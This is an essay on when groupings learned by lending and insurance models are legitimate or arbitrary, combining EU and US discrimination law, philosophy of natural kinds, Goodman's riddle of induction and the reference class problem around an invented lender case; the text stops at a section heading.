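# When Is a Model's Own Grouping of People Legitimate or Arbitrary?

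## Groups a model learns and groups the law protects

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs whose rules come from patterns in data instead of a programmer's instructions. Banks, insurers, employers and shops use these programs, called models, to predict things about people, such as who will repay a loan, crash a car or stay in a job. A model also sorts people into groups as it learns to predict. Some groups follow familiar lines such as age or income, but a model may also give similar scores to people who apply for credit late at night, type in short bursts and keep their phone screens dim. That group has no name, and its members don't know they belong to it.

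A learned grouping is a way of sorting people that a model forms in training, either as a set or as a scale on which people score higher or lower. Discrimination law mostly concerns other groupings, by sex, ethnicity, religion and a few more traits named in statutes. When a learned grouping stands in for one of those traits, lawyers and computer scientists have a fairly well developed account of what is wrong with using it. Their account is much less developed for other learned groupings, and it is not obvious what could make one legitimate or what calling it arbitrary would mean. Philosophers have worked on both what makes one classification better than another and what makes discrimination wrong, though usually with other cases in mind.

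### How a model comes to group people

Most models that help make decisions about people are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) illustrates this with a spam filter. The program is given a million emails, 60 percent of which people have labelled as spam. It finds features that go with the label, such as length, certain words, spelling errors and the sender, and uses them to classify new messages. A bank can do the same with old loans. Each past borrower's features are recorded with a label, repaid or defaulted, and training produces a rule, for example that applicants with certain characteristics have a 5 percent chance of defaulting.

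The rule picks out a group, everyone with those characteristics. The group is easier to see in some types of model than in others. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions (is the loan above €5,000? has the applicant moved house this year?) to sort people into boxes, each with its own default rate. A regression model multiplies each of a person's features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, without sorting people into boxes.

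Clustering groups people without using labels. The analyst supplies a table of people and their features, and the program looks for groups whose members resemble one another. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, say five, but doesn't specify what each group represents. The program places five centre points among the data and assigns each person to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes group.

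Neural networks first turn the raw record of a person into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that person. People the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Suppose the list had only two numbers. Ann at (0.9, 0.2) and Bo at (0.8, 0.3) would be about 0.14 apart, while Cy at (−0.7, 0.1) would be about 1.6 from Ann. A real list may have hundreds of numbers. Training sets them to whatever values improve the predictions, and researchers need separate methods to find out what any of them represents.

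An embedding can group people into sets or along a scale. If a few hundred people form a clump with empty space around it, the clump is a set, and each person is either in it or not. If people are spread evenly along some direction, that direction is a scale, and it doesn't define a group until somebody chooses a cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar distinction for a model's output, which can be binary (high risk or low risk) or a continuous number between 0 and 1. Lenders have to turn numbers into sets because they either approve or refuse each applicant. If the cutoff is the top 8 percent of 10,000 people, the risky group has 800 members. Moving the cutoff to 7 percent removes 100 of them, though nothing about those people has changed.

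An objection to a learned grouping may concern whether the model represents it, whether a decision uses it, or what that decision does to people, and arguments go wrong when they confuse these. A model represents a grouping if someone could recover it from the model's numbers. A decision uses the grouping if an applicant placed differently in it might have received a different answer. People may lose money or a flat because of the decision, or it may not affect them at all. A speech model may well represent regional accents that no decision uses. A bank may use the same risk score to refuse loans or to give risky borrowers longer to repay. Some scholars surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resist judging a score's fairness apart from its likely use, which is reasonable when the score has only one plausible use. Still, how well a grouping describes people doesn't determine how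 much harm it does.

### Protected grounds, discrimination and proxies

A protected ground is a trait on which discrimination law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. European Union directives name racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though not all of them in every setting. The directive on employment covers age, for example, but the one on goods and services does not. Other texts, such as Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, end their list with open wording like "other status". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius collect four reasons for treating a ground as suspect: people cannot change some of these traits, decisions based on them tend to rest on prejudice or crude stereotypes, the groups concerned are often vulnerable, and many of those groups have a history of exclusion, which makes hostility more likely to influence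 the decision. None of these reasons applies well to phone settings.

Direct discrimination is the simple case. Article 2 of the EU's race directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), defines it as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. An early computerised example was a British medical school's admissions program in the 1980s. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that the employee who wrote it wanted to reproduce human selectors' past choices, and gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants to get a good match.

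Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, even if it doesn't mention ethnicity. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights that proof of intent is unnecessary. The organisation can defend the practice with an objective and reasonable justification, which requires a legitimate aim and means reasonably proportionate to it. The claimant also has to show the disparity first, which is hard from outside the organisation. For example, a woman whose loan application is refused on a bank's website can't see what share of women the bank refuses.

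American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact, and disparate impact has recently lost regulatory support in credit. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, removed the "effects test" from its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress on the rule, gives its effective date as 21 July. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for one of the organisations representing them. Whoever wins, the dispute concerns disparities between protected groups. Even before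 April, the effects test did not apply to a grouping that produced no such disparity.

Most of the worry about discrimination by machine learning concerns proxies, features that stand in for another trait because the two correlate. If a lender removes race from its data, the model may still use ZIP code, which predicts repayment and, because of housing segregation, also tracks race. Scholars dispute what makes a correlated feature a proxy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts. On the first, strong correlation is enough, though it is unclear how strong it must be, or in which direction. (Nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but most women never attended one.) A stricter account requires that the feature predict the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. ZIP code is then not a proxy, since it also carries information about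 wealth. On a historical account, what matters is why the correlation exists, and ZIP code is a proxy because past discrimination helped determine where people live. On the last account, a feature becomes a proxy when someone chooses it in order to select by the protected trait.

### Group 2

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius constructed two cases to see what remains when proxies are removed. An electricity company looks at people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987. Five percent of them have left without paying their debts, and the company has written off an average of €1,000 for each. It therefore demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone with that profile and €100 from their neighbours, on whom it has lost nothing. In the "Proxy Group 1" case, 90 percent of the people with the profile have dark skin, and 95 percent of the neighbours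 are white. The company doesn't know this, but its deposit rule is still a clear candidate for indirect discrimination unless the company can justify it.

"Group 2" has the same profile, the same debts and the same deposit, and differs only in its make-up. Ethnicity, sex and age occur in it in the same proportions as in the whole country, so membership does not predict any protected trait. This cannot be true of age, because the profile includes a range of birth years. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the case far-fetched and offer it only for analysis, and it still serves that purpose despite the error.

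They think the deposit could still be unfair, for several different reasons. It might deepen inequality if Group 2 happened to be mostly poor. They recall an American online store that charged rural customers more because those customers had few shops nearby, so city dwellers, who were richer on average, paid less. This objection depends on who is in the group, and it doesn't apply if Group 2 is as well off as everyone else. The prediction might also be wrong about individuals. Ninety-five percent of Group 2 never miss a payment, yet they must all pay a €1,000 deposit, although on these figures the company's expected loss per member is €50. But the same objection applies to nearly every statistical rule, including rules that use credit records, which consumers may well find reasonable. The objection that fits Group 2 in particular is that the criteria look irrelevant, since the make of a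 car seems to have nothing to do with paying for electricity.

The same complaint applies to two more of their examples. In the first, which is hypothetical, an online store finds that most users of a certain web browser pay less attention to prices, and charges them extra. The second is a real case from 2015, when the Dutch consumers' association, Consumentenbond, found that a man in The Hague paid €105 more than his neighbour for the same car insurance. He lived at number 83A and the neighbour at 83. According to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015), the association compared 31 insurers in the province of Utrecht. Seventeen used general postcodes, seven of those also used the postcode's letters, and three used the letter after the house number. One of the three, SNS Reaal, declined to explain, citing competition. Another insurer, ASR, attributed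 such price differences to streets that mix several types of home.

A house letter is on no list of protected grounds, but the case should not be treated as a real-life Group 2. ASR's answer hints at the reason, and so does Marvin van Bekkum, a lawyer and computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on insurers' use of AI. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, he reports that insurers point to a statistical correlation between the house number and, for example, income or crime in the neighbourhood. Dutch people with a migration background are on average poorer than those without one, so the house letter may be a weak proxy for ethnicity. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that harm to protected groups and other unfair differentiation overlap in practice.

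The Dutch practice is better evidence of how people react to a criterion whose logic they cannot see. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults about various ways of setting a premium. Respondents rated house-number criteria the least logical of all, and their ratings of logic accounted for 84 percent of the variation in their ratings of fairness. Part of that relationship may reflect a general distaste for insurers, because the same people answered both questions in one eight-minute questionnaire and disliked most of the practices. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues caution that a practice is not necessarily unfair because a majority thinks it is, and they note that most of the practices in the survey do not violate non-discrimination law.

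### An invented lender

Group 2 has a birth year in its profile, and house letters may correlate with income. The following invented case is cleaner. A lender trains a model on old loans and runs it on 10,000 new applicants. The model picks out 800 based on a mix of typing rhythm, time of day and phone settings. As a trial, the lender makes all 10,000 loans anyway. Twelve percent of the 800 default, compared with 6 percent of the rest. The 800 have the same make-up as the full applicant pool by sex, ethnicity and age, singly or in combination.

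The group of 800 has 96 defaults, and the other 9,200 people have 552. The gap between the two default rates is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. But 704 of the 800 repay, and the group accounts for only 15 percent of all defaults.

The grouping does not correlate with sex, ethnicity or age, it cannot owe its predictive power to them, and the lender was not aiming at anyone. It is therefore not a proxy on three of the four accounts. To rule out the historical account, we also assume that no past injustice against a protected group explains why the 800 share their habits. This assumption is needed because the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, argues that a proxy need not correlate with the protected trait at all. There is also no disparity by sex, ethnicity or age on which to base a claim of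 indirect discrimination.

The example leaves open whether the 800 are poorer than the other applicants, and whether they form a cluster in the model's embedding or are simply the top 8 percent on a scale that includes everyone. No real data set would match the population this neatly, but the neat match removes the familiar objections, so we can see whether any others remain.

Suppose the lender starts refusing people who fit the pattern. Whether that is a legitimate way to sort applicants or an arbitrary one depends largely on what "arbitrary" means, and people use the word for at least three complaints. One is that the grouping reflects no structure in the world, and the 800 go together only because of how a program happened to divide its data. Another is that there are no good reasons to use the grouping. A third is that nobody could justify it to the person it affects.

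One of these complaints can be justified when another is not. Blood groups are real biological categories, but a bank would have no good reason to price loans by them. A lottery for scarce school places sorts children at random, yet the school can justify it to the parents of those who lose. The lender has an ordinary commercial reason, since the people it refuses default twice as often as the others. But if one of the 704 who would have repaid asks what her typing has to do with the refusal, the lender may have no answer.

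## The view that a grouping must match a real kind

One defense against the charge that a grouping is arbitrary is that nobody invented it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing a subject at its natural joints, not hacking through it like a clumsy butcher. Philosophers still use this image for the idea that the world has its own divisions and that a sound classification follows them. For a lender, this would mean that a model may group applicants only if they already belong to the same real kind.

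John Stuart Mill turned the idea into a test in 1843. He observed that white things have little in common apart from being white, so someone who learns that a thing is white still doesn't know whether it floats or is good to eat. The members of what he called a real kind share an indefinite number of properties, and investigators keep finding more. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) quotes Mill's claim that such groups "do not depend upon an arbitrary choice of the naturalist". Khalidi points out that anyone who knows a sample is beryllium can predict that it will melt at 1,560 kelvin, along with many of its other properties. By contrast, his laptop and a pineapple he bought both weigh a kilogram, but he can't infer anything else about either from that fact.

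The main argument for believing in real kinds is that some classifications work far better than others. Chemists who sort substances by element can predict how a new sample will behave, explain why, and build things that rely on it. If the elements were only a convenient way of talking, this success would be a coincidence. A sceptic can point out that American and British butchers cut up a cow along different lines, and that neither set of cuts is the true one. Khalidi accepts that interests guide classification, but he thinks the world has many more divisions than anyone could use, and that our interests determine which of them we name but don't create them. The same individual can therefore belong to several real kinds that cut across one another. For example, an animal can be both a larva and a bee, while other larvae are lobsters.

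This standard is attractive because it doesn't depend on who does the sorting. Doctors used to diagnose women with hysteria, a condition psychiatrists no longer recognise, and a patient could have objected that it didn't exist, whatever her doctor intended. Social kinds can meet the standard as well as biological ones. Khalidi would prefer to drop the word "natural", because he means to contrast these kinds with arbitrary ones, not social ones. Money exists only because people treat it as money, but he still considers it a good candidate for a real kind. So the group of 800 applicants that the invented lender's model picked out doesn't fail the standard merely because phone settings are made by people.

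### Essences, mechanisms and causes

Essentialists give the strictest account of what makes a kind real. They say that each kind has a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has, and that the kind could not exist without them. Many add that these properties are internal to the members and microscopic. Electrons fit this description, with their fixed mass, charge and spin. People with Huntington's disease come close. The disease results from an expanded stretch of a single gene, where a short DNA sequence repeats too many times. People with 40 or more repeats will develop it if they live long enough, and people without the expansion won't. Some people with 36 to 39 repeats fall ill and others never do, so even this boundary isn't sharp. Khalidi objects that essentialism excludes most of the categories scientists use, including biological species, whose members share no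 distinctive genetic sequence. It would also exclude practically any grouping a lender's model could learn, but that doesn't set those groupings apart from most scientific categories.

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, proposed a looser account in 1989. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, though no member needs to have them all. Type 1 diabetes is a human example. The immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and this one process brings about high blood sugar, thirst, tiredness and weight loss. Not every patient loses weight, but a doctor who sees the other signs has good reason to expect it. (Diabetes is itself a failure of homeostasis in the ordinary medical sense. What Boyd's mechanism keeps steady is the association between the properties, not the patient.)

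On Khalidi's simple causal theory, a kind is a cluster of properties with causal links of some sort between them. The theory doesn't require an underlying mechanism, since electrons have no known inner workings and two thermostats may do the same job on different principles. One mechanism may produce all the properties, but each may also bring about the next, or they may share a common origin.

Khalidi applies the theory to autism. If difficulty in communicating, difficulty in social interaction and repetitive behaviour together produce the other features that psychiatrists associate with the condition, then people with all three form a kind. People with only one of them might have little in common with the rest, and Khalidi would give their condition another name. Much also depends on how the traits vary across the population. If definite effects appear above some threshold, the people above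 it can form a kind even though the trait is a matter of degree. Some researchers find a smooth continuum with no bump at the extreme, and if they are right, it would be hard to argue that there is a distinct group.

Pandemics fail Khalidi's test. Three epidemiologists who compared past pandemics listed eight typical features, but concluded that only wide geographical spread was common to every pandemic. Spread doesn't seem to cause any of the other seven features, and plague, cholera and HIV had quite different courses and consequences. One shared property is not enough to make pandemics a kind. Khalidi suspects that the word "pandemic" is more useful for mobilising governments than for scientific explanation.

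In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) requires less of a kind than either Boyd or Khalidi does. A mechanism doesn't guarantee that properties will stay together, because it can fail, as the thermostat in his guest room does when it loses power. And if properties stay together without a mechanism, he sees no reason why they should be less useful to science. He requires only that the properties be stable, so that having some of them is a reliable sign of having the rest. He compares this stability to that of a clique of friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, Sarah and Tim probably are too.

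### What holds the 800 together?

The 800 applicants share an essence only in a trivial sense: meeting the model's criteria is necessary and sufficient for membership because the model defines the group that way. Chemical elements whose names begin with "b" share an essence in the same sense. An applicant might leave the group by turning up the brightness of her screen.

The lender's grouping is more likely to count as a real kind on Boyd's account. Suppose most of the 800 work night shifts. They apply late because that is when they are awake, type in short bursts during breaks, dim their phones in dark rooms, and miss payments because their hours change from week to week. These properties would go together for a reason, so the lender would have found a real kind by accident, although "night workers with unsteady pay" would describe it better than anything about phones.

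The lender's figures fit a different explanation equally well. Suppose that 100 of the 800 work for one failing delivery company and default at a rate of 54 percent, while the other 700 default at 6 percent, like everyone else. That makes 54 plus 42 defaults, or 96, the number the lender recorded. The 800 would then be like jade, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains, is two distinct minerals with one name.

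The lender can't tell from the default rate which story is true, because the rate describes the group and not its members. Every sample of beryllium melts at 1,560 kelvin, but each applicant either repays or defaults, and 12 percent is the share who default. Nor can the lender assume that each applicant had a 12 percent chance of defaulting, because if the second story is true, none of them did. On the evidence the lender has, the 800 are more like pandemics than like people with diabetes.

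Slater's test would let the lender learn more without a theory of causes. Suppose that a fifth of all applicants keep their screens dim. If the share is also a fifth among those who type in bursts late at night, dim screens are unrelated to the other habits, and the 800 are just the people who happen to combine them. If the share is four fifths, the habits look more like a clique, and the lender could then check whether these people also share properties the model never used, such as how often they change jobs. The lender should also look at the default rate on either side of the cutoff. If the rate climbs steadily along the model's scale, with no threshold, the line at 8 percent reflects the lender's choice rather than a division among the applicants.

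The answer also matters to applicants. A lender that learned about the delivery company could ask them where they work, and would have no reason to refuse the other 700.

### Real kinds and fair treatment

None of these philosophers proposed real kinds as a test of fairness. Khalidi writes that kinds have no normative dimension because "they are just there in the world", and he accepts that a psychiatric label can harm people even if the category is sound. Still, it is easy to confuse whether a group is real with whether it is fair to use. A lender may defend its model by saying that the groups it finds are real, and a critic may object that they aren't. Both assume that whether the groups are real affects how the lender may treat people.

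Huntington's disease is a problem for the lender's side of that assumption. An employer might have a healthy 25-year-old applicant tested, learn that she carries the expanded gene, and turn her down. The kind is as real as any in medicine, and it is relevant to the employer because she is likely to become too ill to work in middle age. The refusal still looks wrong. She can do the job now and perhaps for another 15 years, and if other employers did the same, she would be unable to find work long before she had any symptoms. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers with 15 or more workers to use genetic information in hiring.

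Matching a real kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for a grouping to be fair. A swimming pool that admits everyone who has paid the entry fee, and nobody else, treats people fairly if the price is reasonable, even though payment may be all the swimmers have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives culinary vegetables and cars made in Germany as examples of groupings that are not natural, because they reflect human interests, but are not arbitrary either. Similarly, there is no natural division between exam candidates who score 59 and those who score 60, yet the examiners can justify a pass mark of 60 if they announced it beforehand and the exam tests the right things.

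The payers may be a real kind, since Khalidi allows kinds with only two properties if one regularly causes the other, and paying the fee regularly causes people to get in. But the pool's own rule would then have created the kind. The lender could do the same for the 800 by refusing them all, since their typing habits would then regularly cause refusals. Any rule would pass this test once somebody enforced it, so the test can't separate fair rules from unfair ones.

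The critic's complaint is therefore weaker than it first seemed. If the 800 share nothing except the model's criteria, there is reason to doubt that their default rate will last and to look for the people who account for it, but it doesn't yet follow that the lender has wronged anyone.

### Kinds judged by their aims

Some philosophers of science think it is a mistake to ask whether a kind is real without asking what it is for. Brigandt argues in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’* that nature has so many divisions that human aims have to determine which are relevant, and that aims also determine where the boundaries should run. Others had already made this point about scientific aims such as explanation. Brigandt extends it to ethical and political aims, and takes several of his examples from psychiatry. A wide definition of a disorder gives more people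 a claim to treatment, while a narrow one spares more people the stigma of a diagnosis. Psychiatrists can't decide how to balance these effects by measuring how well the symptoms cluster.

Brigandt doesn't think that every aim is legitimate. Until the 1970s, standard definitions of major depression required prolonged sadness out of proportion to anything that had happened to the patient. Later definitions also included briefer reactions to stressful events. Brigandt follows Allen Horwitz, who attributes the change partly to psychiatrists' wish to establish their field as a genuine medical specialty, and partly to drug companies, which needed a listed disorder to get new antidepressants approved. The companies' interests, at least, were not a good reason to change the definition.

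Racial justice, on the other hand, can be a good reason. The philosopher Nancy Potter argues that oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis American psychiatrists often give to boys whose teachers report them for acting out, is itself biased against Black boys. She thinks some of their defiance is a rational response to the way race works at school. She therefore wants psychiatrists to rewrite the category or perhaps give it up, not just apply it more carefully.

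Khalidi rejects this approach. He holds that investigators identify real kinds when they pursue knowledge, and that other interests tend to lead them away from the causes. Brigandt answers that practical aims also require knowledge of causes, since nobody can cure a disease or reduce discrimination without understanding how it works. He seems to be right, but this shows only that good aims are compatible with finding real kinds. Commercial aims can require knowledge of causes too, since a drug company needs to know what its drug does.

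Ludwig (2023), in *From naturalness to materiality*, argues against trying to separate natural kinds from arbitrary ones. He thinks most categories pick out something material, and the interesting questions are how far people could have drawn them differently and for what purposes. He worries that talk of natural kinds makes political choices look like discoveries. He gives the example of phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Some of the features phrenologists described were real but revealed very little, like the shape of an earlobe. Others, such as a cranial area for benevolence, didn't exist at all. A lender that describes the 800 as people who type in a certain way and default somewhat more often is describing real features, as phrenologists sometimes did. If it calls them irresponsible, it is reading a character trait into those features,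 as phrenologists did with benevolence.

Brigandt and Ludwig keep the idea that the world constrains classifications, but they give up much of the original view. If ethical aims help determine whether a category is good, then matching the world can't be what makes it legitimate. The facts still limit the choice, since a lender whose grouping tracks no real difference between borrowers won't avoid any losses. But the justification has to come from the aims and from how the lender pursues them.

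A respectable aim isn't enough either. The employer who turns down the woman with the Huntington's gene has an ordinary aim, which is to save on training and sick pay. Brigandt could reply that her interests count too, since he says classifications should reflect the interests of the people they affect. He cites proposals to give patients a part in drawing up psychiatric categories. Patients can ask for this because they know their diagnosis, but the 800 don't know that anyone has grouped them together.

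## The view that a grouping must support reliable prediction

A lender is likely to defend its grouping of the 800 on the simpler ground that it predicts default. People who fit the pattern defaulted twice as often as the rest, so the next people who fit it probably will too. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this inference needs an argument, however obvious it looks, because the same records support any number of predictions that contradict one another.

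### Green, grue and the next borrower

Some observations support a general claim and others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives an example of each. One piece of copper conducting electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room being a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the descriptions. A description is projectible if its observed instances give good reason to expect the same of unobserved ones, and Goodman's riddle is how to tell which descriptions are projectible.

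Suppose a gemmologist has examined hundreds of emeralds and found every one green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before a set date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald the gemmologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. But the two claims lead to different predictions about the first new emerald that anyone examines in 2030, which has to be blue to be grue. (No stone has to change colour, because the definition depends on when people first examine each stone.) Everyone would expect that emerald to be green, but the gemmologist's observations don't explain why.

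The wording of a definition can't separate good descriptions from bad ones. "Grue" may look like a trick word because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman showed that the definition of "green" can mention one too. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are either examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen".

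Records about people can fit several rules that make different predictions. Suppose a small lender has 330 past borrowers. Thirty applied after midnight with dimmed screens, and all of them defaulted. The other 300 applied in the daytime with bright screens, and all of them repaid. These records fit both the rule that people who apply after midnight default and the rule that people who dim their screens default. The next applicant applies at one in the morning with her screen at full brightness. She will default if the first rule is right and repay if the second is. More old records wouldn't show which rule is right if the two habits always went together in them. A program could also find a third rule, that people default if they apply after midnight before 2030 or at midday from 2030 onwards. It fits all 330 borrowers too, though no loan officer would take it seriously.

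### Entrenchment and similarity

Goodman answered by looking at the history of the words. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate that picks out the same things, in past predictions. People have made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. In Goodman's full definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it has supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to come, and if no better-entrenched rival has overridden it and no conflict with a rival remains unresolved.

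This rule rules out the midday hypothesis, but it doesn't settle the conflict between midnight and dim screens, because lenders have no long record of using either. Goodman called hypotheses in such an unresolved conflict nonprojectible. A new description can inherit some entrenchment from an older one that it derives from, so the midnight hypothesis would gain some if the lender learned that its midnight applicants were night workers with unsteady pay. Otherwise, a newly learned grouping starts with no record of use, however well it fits the data.

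Many philosophers have found this answer unsatisfying. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Howard Kahane argued as early as the 1960s that it doesn't solve the riddle. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) calls it somewhat pessimistic, since people's habits of classification may be a historical accident.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that similarity between instances supports induction. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds when one of the grue ones is green and the other blue. Evolution shaped people's senses to notice some similarities and not others, because ancestors who tracked useful similarities were more likely to survive. That gives us some reason to trust the groupings that strike us as natural. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that Quine expected each mature science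 to replace the general notion of similarity with something more specific, as zoologists do when they compare animals by how recently they shared an ancestor.

A model's embedding also contains a notion of similarity, but it comes from training, not evolution. Quine's reassurance therefore doesn't cover the 800 people, who wouldn't strike anyone as alike. His remarks about mature science could still support grouping them, because he thought successful prediction could justify a grouping that nobody would have noticed unaided.

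Entrenchment isn't a moral test, and Goodman didn't offer it as one. Racial categories are among the most entrenched descriptions of people. In the 1930s, American federal appraisers graded neighbourhoods for mortgage lending partly by residents' race. If race and screen brightness fitted a lender's records equally well but led to different predictions about the next applicant, Goodman's rule would favour the prediction based on race. Being new doesn't make a grouping faulty either. Doctors had no record of predictions from blood pressure until they could measure it.

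### The case for judging people by groups

People can't avoid generalizing about one another, whatever the right answer to Goodman is. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the best-known case for doing so openly in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He counts a generalization as sound if the trait is more common in the group than in the wider population, even if most of the group lack it. Most bulldogs may have healthy hips, but if hip trouble is more common in bulldogs than in dogs generally, a buyer has reason to consider the breed. He calls a generalization spurious if there is no such difference, as with star signs. By this standard the lender's generalization about the 800 is sound, even though 88 percent of them repay.

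People who object to this kind of reasoning often ask to be treated as individuals, but individual assessment also relies on generalization. Schauer considered the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60 (Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007). Plenty of 61-year-olds could have flown safely, and the obvious alternative was to test each pilot. But a doctor who finds a narrowed artery still reasons from what happened to other people with narrowed arteries. The test replaces a crude generalization with a finer one, which may be a great improvement.

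Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, makes a similar case for statistical scoring. If people with more than two credit cards have had payment difficulties more often than people with one or two, a model will give them a higher probability of insolvency. Hinsch thinks everyone forms expectations this way and sees nothing impermissible in it in itself. He also considers an ambitious young woman whom an employer passes over because women leave senior jobs early more often than men. She complains, "Don't judge me by my group!" Hinsch thinks the problem in such cases is more the lack of information than the probabilistic reasoning. An estimate that ignores her education and record is unreliable and, he thinks, to some extent unfair.

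The defence doesn't justify every use of a reliable grouping. A 12 percent default rate can justify charging more for a loan, but not believing that a given applicant will default. Ganya (2024), in *The credence of statistical generalisations should not categorically license outright rational belief*, argues on moral grounds against drawing that kind of conclusion from statistics in medicine. Schauer didn't think it was always fair to use a sound generalization. He argued that it can be right to ignore race or sex even when they are predictive, partly because people tend to give such traits more weight than the statistics support.

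### When an accurate rate misleads

A generalization can pass Schauer's test, which compares rates, and still be defective. In *Beyond accuracy*, the philosopher Jessie Munton (2019) distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability. Someone who believes a statistic also assumes, usually implicitly, something about the circumstances in which it would still hold. Munton calls this the statistic's modal profile. If the assumption is wrong, the believer will make mistakes whenever she applies the statistic outside its proper range, even if the statistic itself is accurate.

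Suppose again that workers at one failing delivery company account for all the extra defaults among the 800. The 12 percent default rate is accurate for this year's applicants who fit the pattern, but the lender has mistaken a fact about one employer for a fact about a way of typing. By next year the company has closed and its workers have found other jobs. A new group of 800 who type the same way would default at the same rate as everyone else, with about 48 defaults instead of 96.

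Munton argues that this flaw occurs in harmless generalizations as well as morally charged ones, and that it can explain why generalizations about demographic groups cause concern. To take Hinsch's example, suppose women in some country leave senior jobs early because childcare is expensive. An employer who attributes their leaving to something about women will expect them to leave at the same rate after childcare becomes free, and will expect the same rate among women who have no children.

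Statistics about one group don't by themselves justify predictions about another. Jessica (2024), in the statistics blog post *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, quotes an old paper by John Tukey and Jerome Cornfield on experiments with fruit flies. The statistics support a conclusion only about the race of flies in the experiment, but geneticists usually extend it to the whole species or further, often wisely. A lender makes the same kind of extension when it applies the default rate of past borrowers to new applicants. It may be right to do so, but it needs reasons from outside its loan records, such as knowledge of why people default.

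Refusals make the mistake harder to discover. If the lender turns away everyone who fits the pattern, it will never learn that next year's 800 would have repaid as often as anyone else. Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, describes a related tension, in which a norm of matching beliefs to the evidence can help people know how the world is while making it harder to learn how it could be.

### One applicant, several default rates

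Even a lender whose rates are accurate and stable has to decide which of them applies to the person in front of it. Suppose one of the 10,000 applicants is a nurse with three credit cards who fits the typing pattern. The lender could look her up under any of these groups:

| Group | People | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10,000 | 648 | 6.5% |
| People who fit the typing pattern | 800 | 96 | 12% |
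| People with three or more credit cards | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Nurses | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Nurses who fit the typing pattern | 20 | 1 | 5% |

If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10 percent, it will refuse the nurse as one of the 800 but not as a member of any other group, even though all five rates are accurate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability assigned to her depends on which class the lender uses.

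The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. These two aims conflict, because a narrower class usually has fewer people in it, which makes its statistics less reliable. Nurses who fit the typing pattern are a narrower class than nurses in general, but one default among 20 such nurses is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 25 percent. If the lender narrows the class further to those with three credit cards, it may have two or three people left. With enough further details, the class shrinks to the applicant herself, who hasn't had a loan yet. The lender has to stop narrowing at some point, which depends on how much data it has and how much uncertainty it will accept.

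The problem remains when a model uses hundreds of features. The lender could train a second model on the same loans, and that model might also pick out 800 people with 96 defaults among them, but with only 300 people in common with the first group. The lender would refuse the other 500 people in the first group under the first model and approve them under the second, even though both groups have the same default rate. A lender that says the nurse "is" a 12 percent risk leaves out that another model, just as good by this measure, might have put her in a different group.

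### Predictive features that people cannot see

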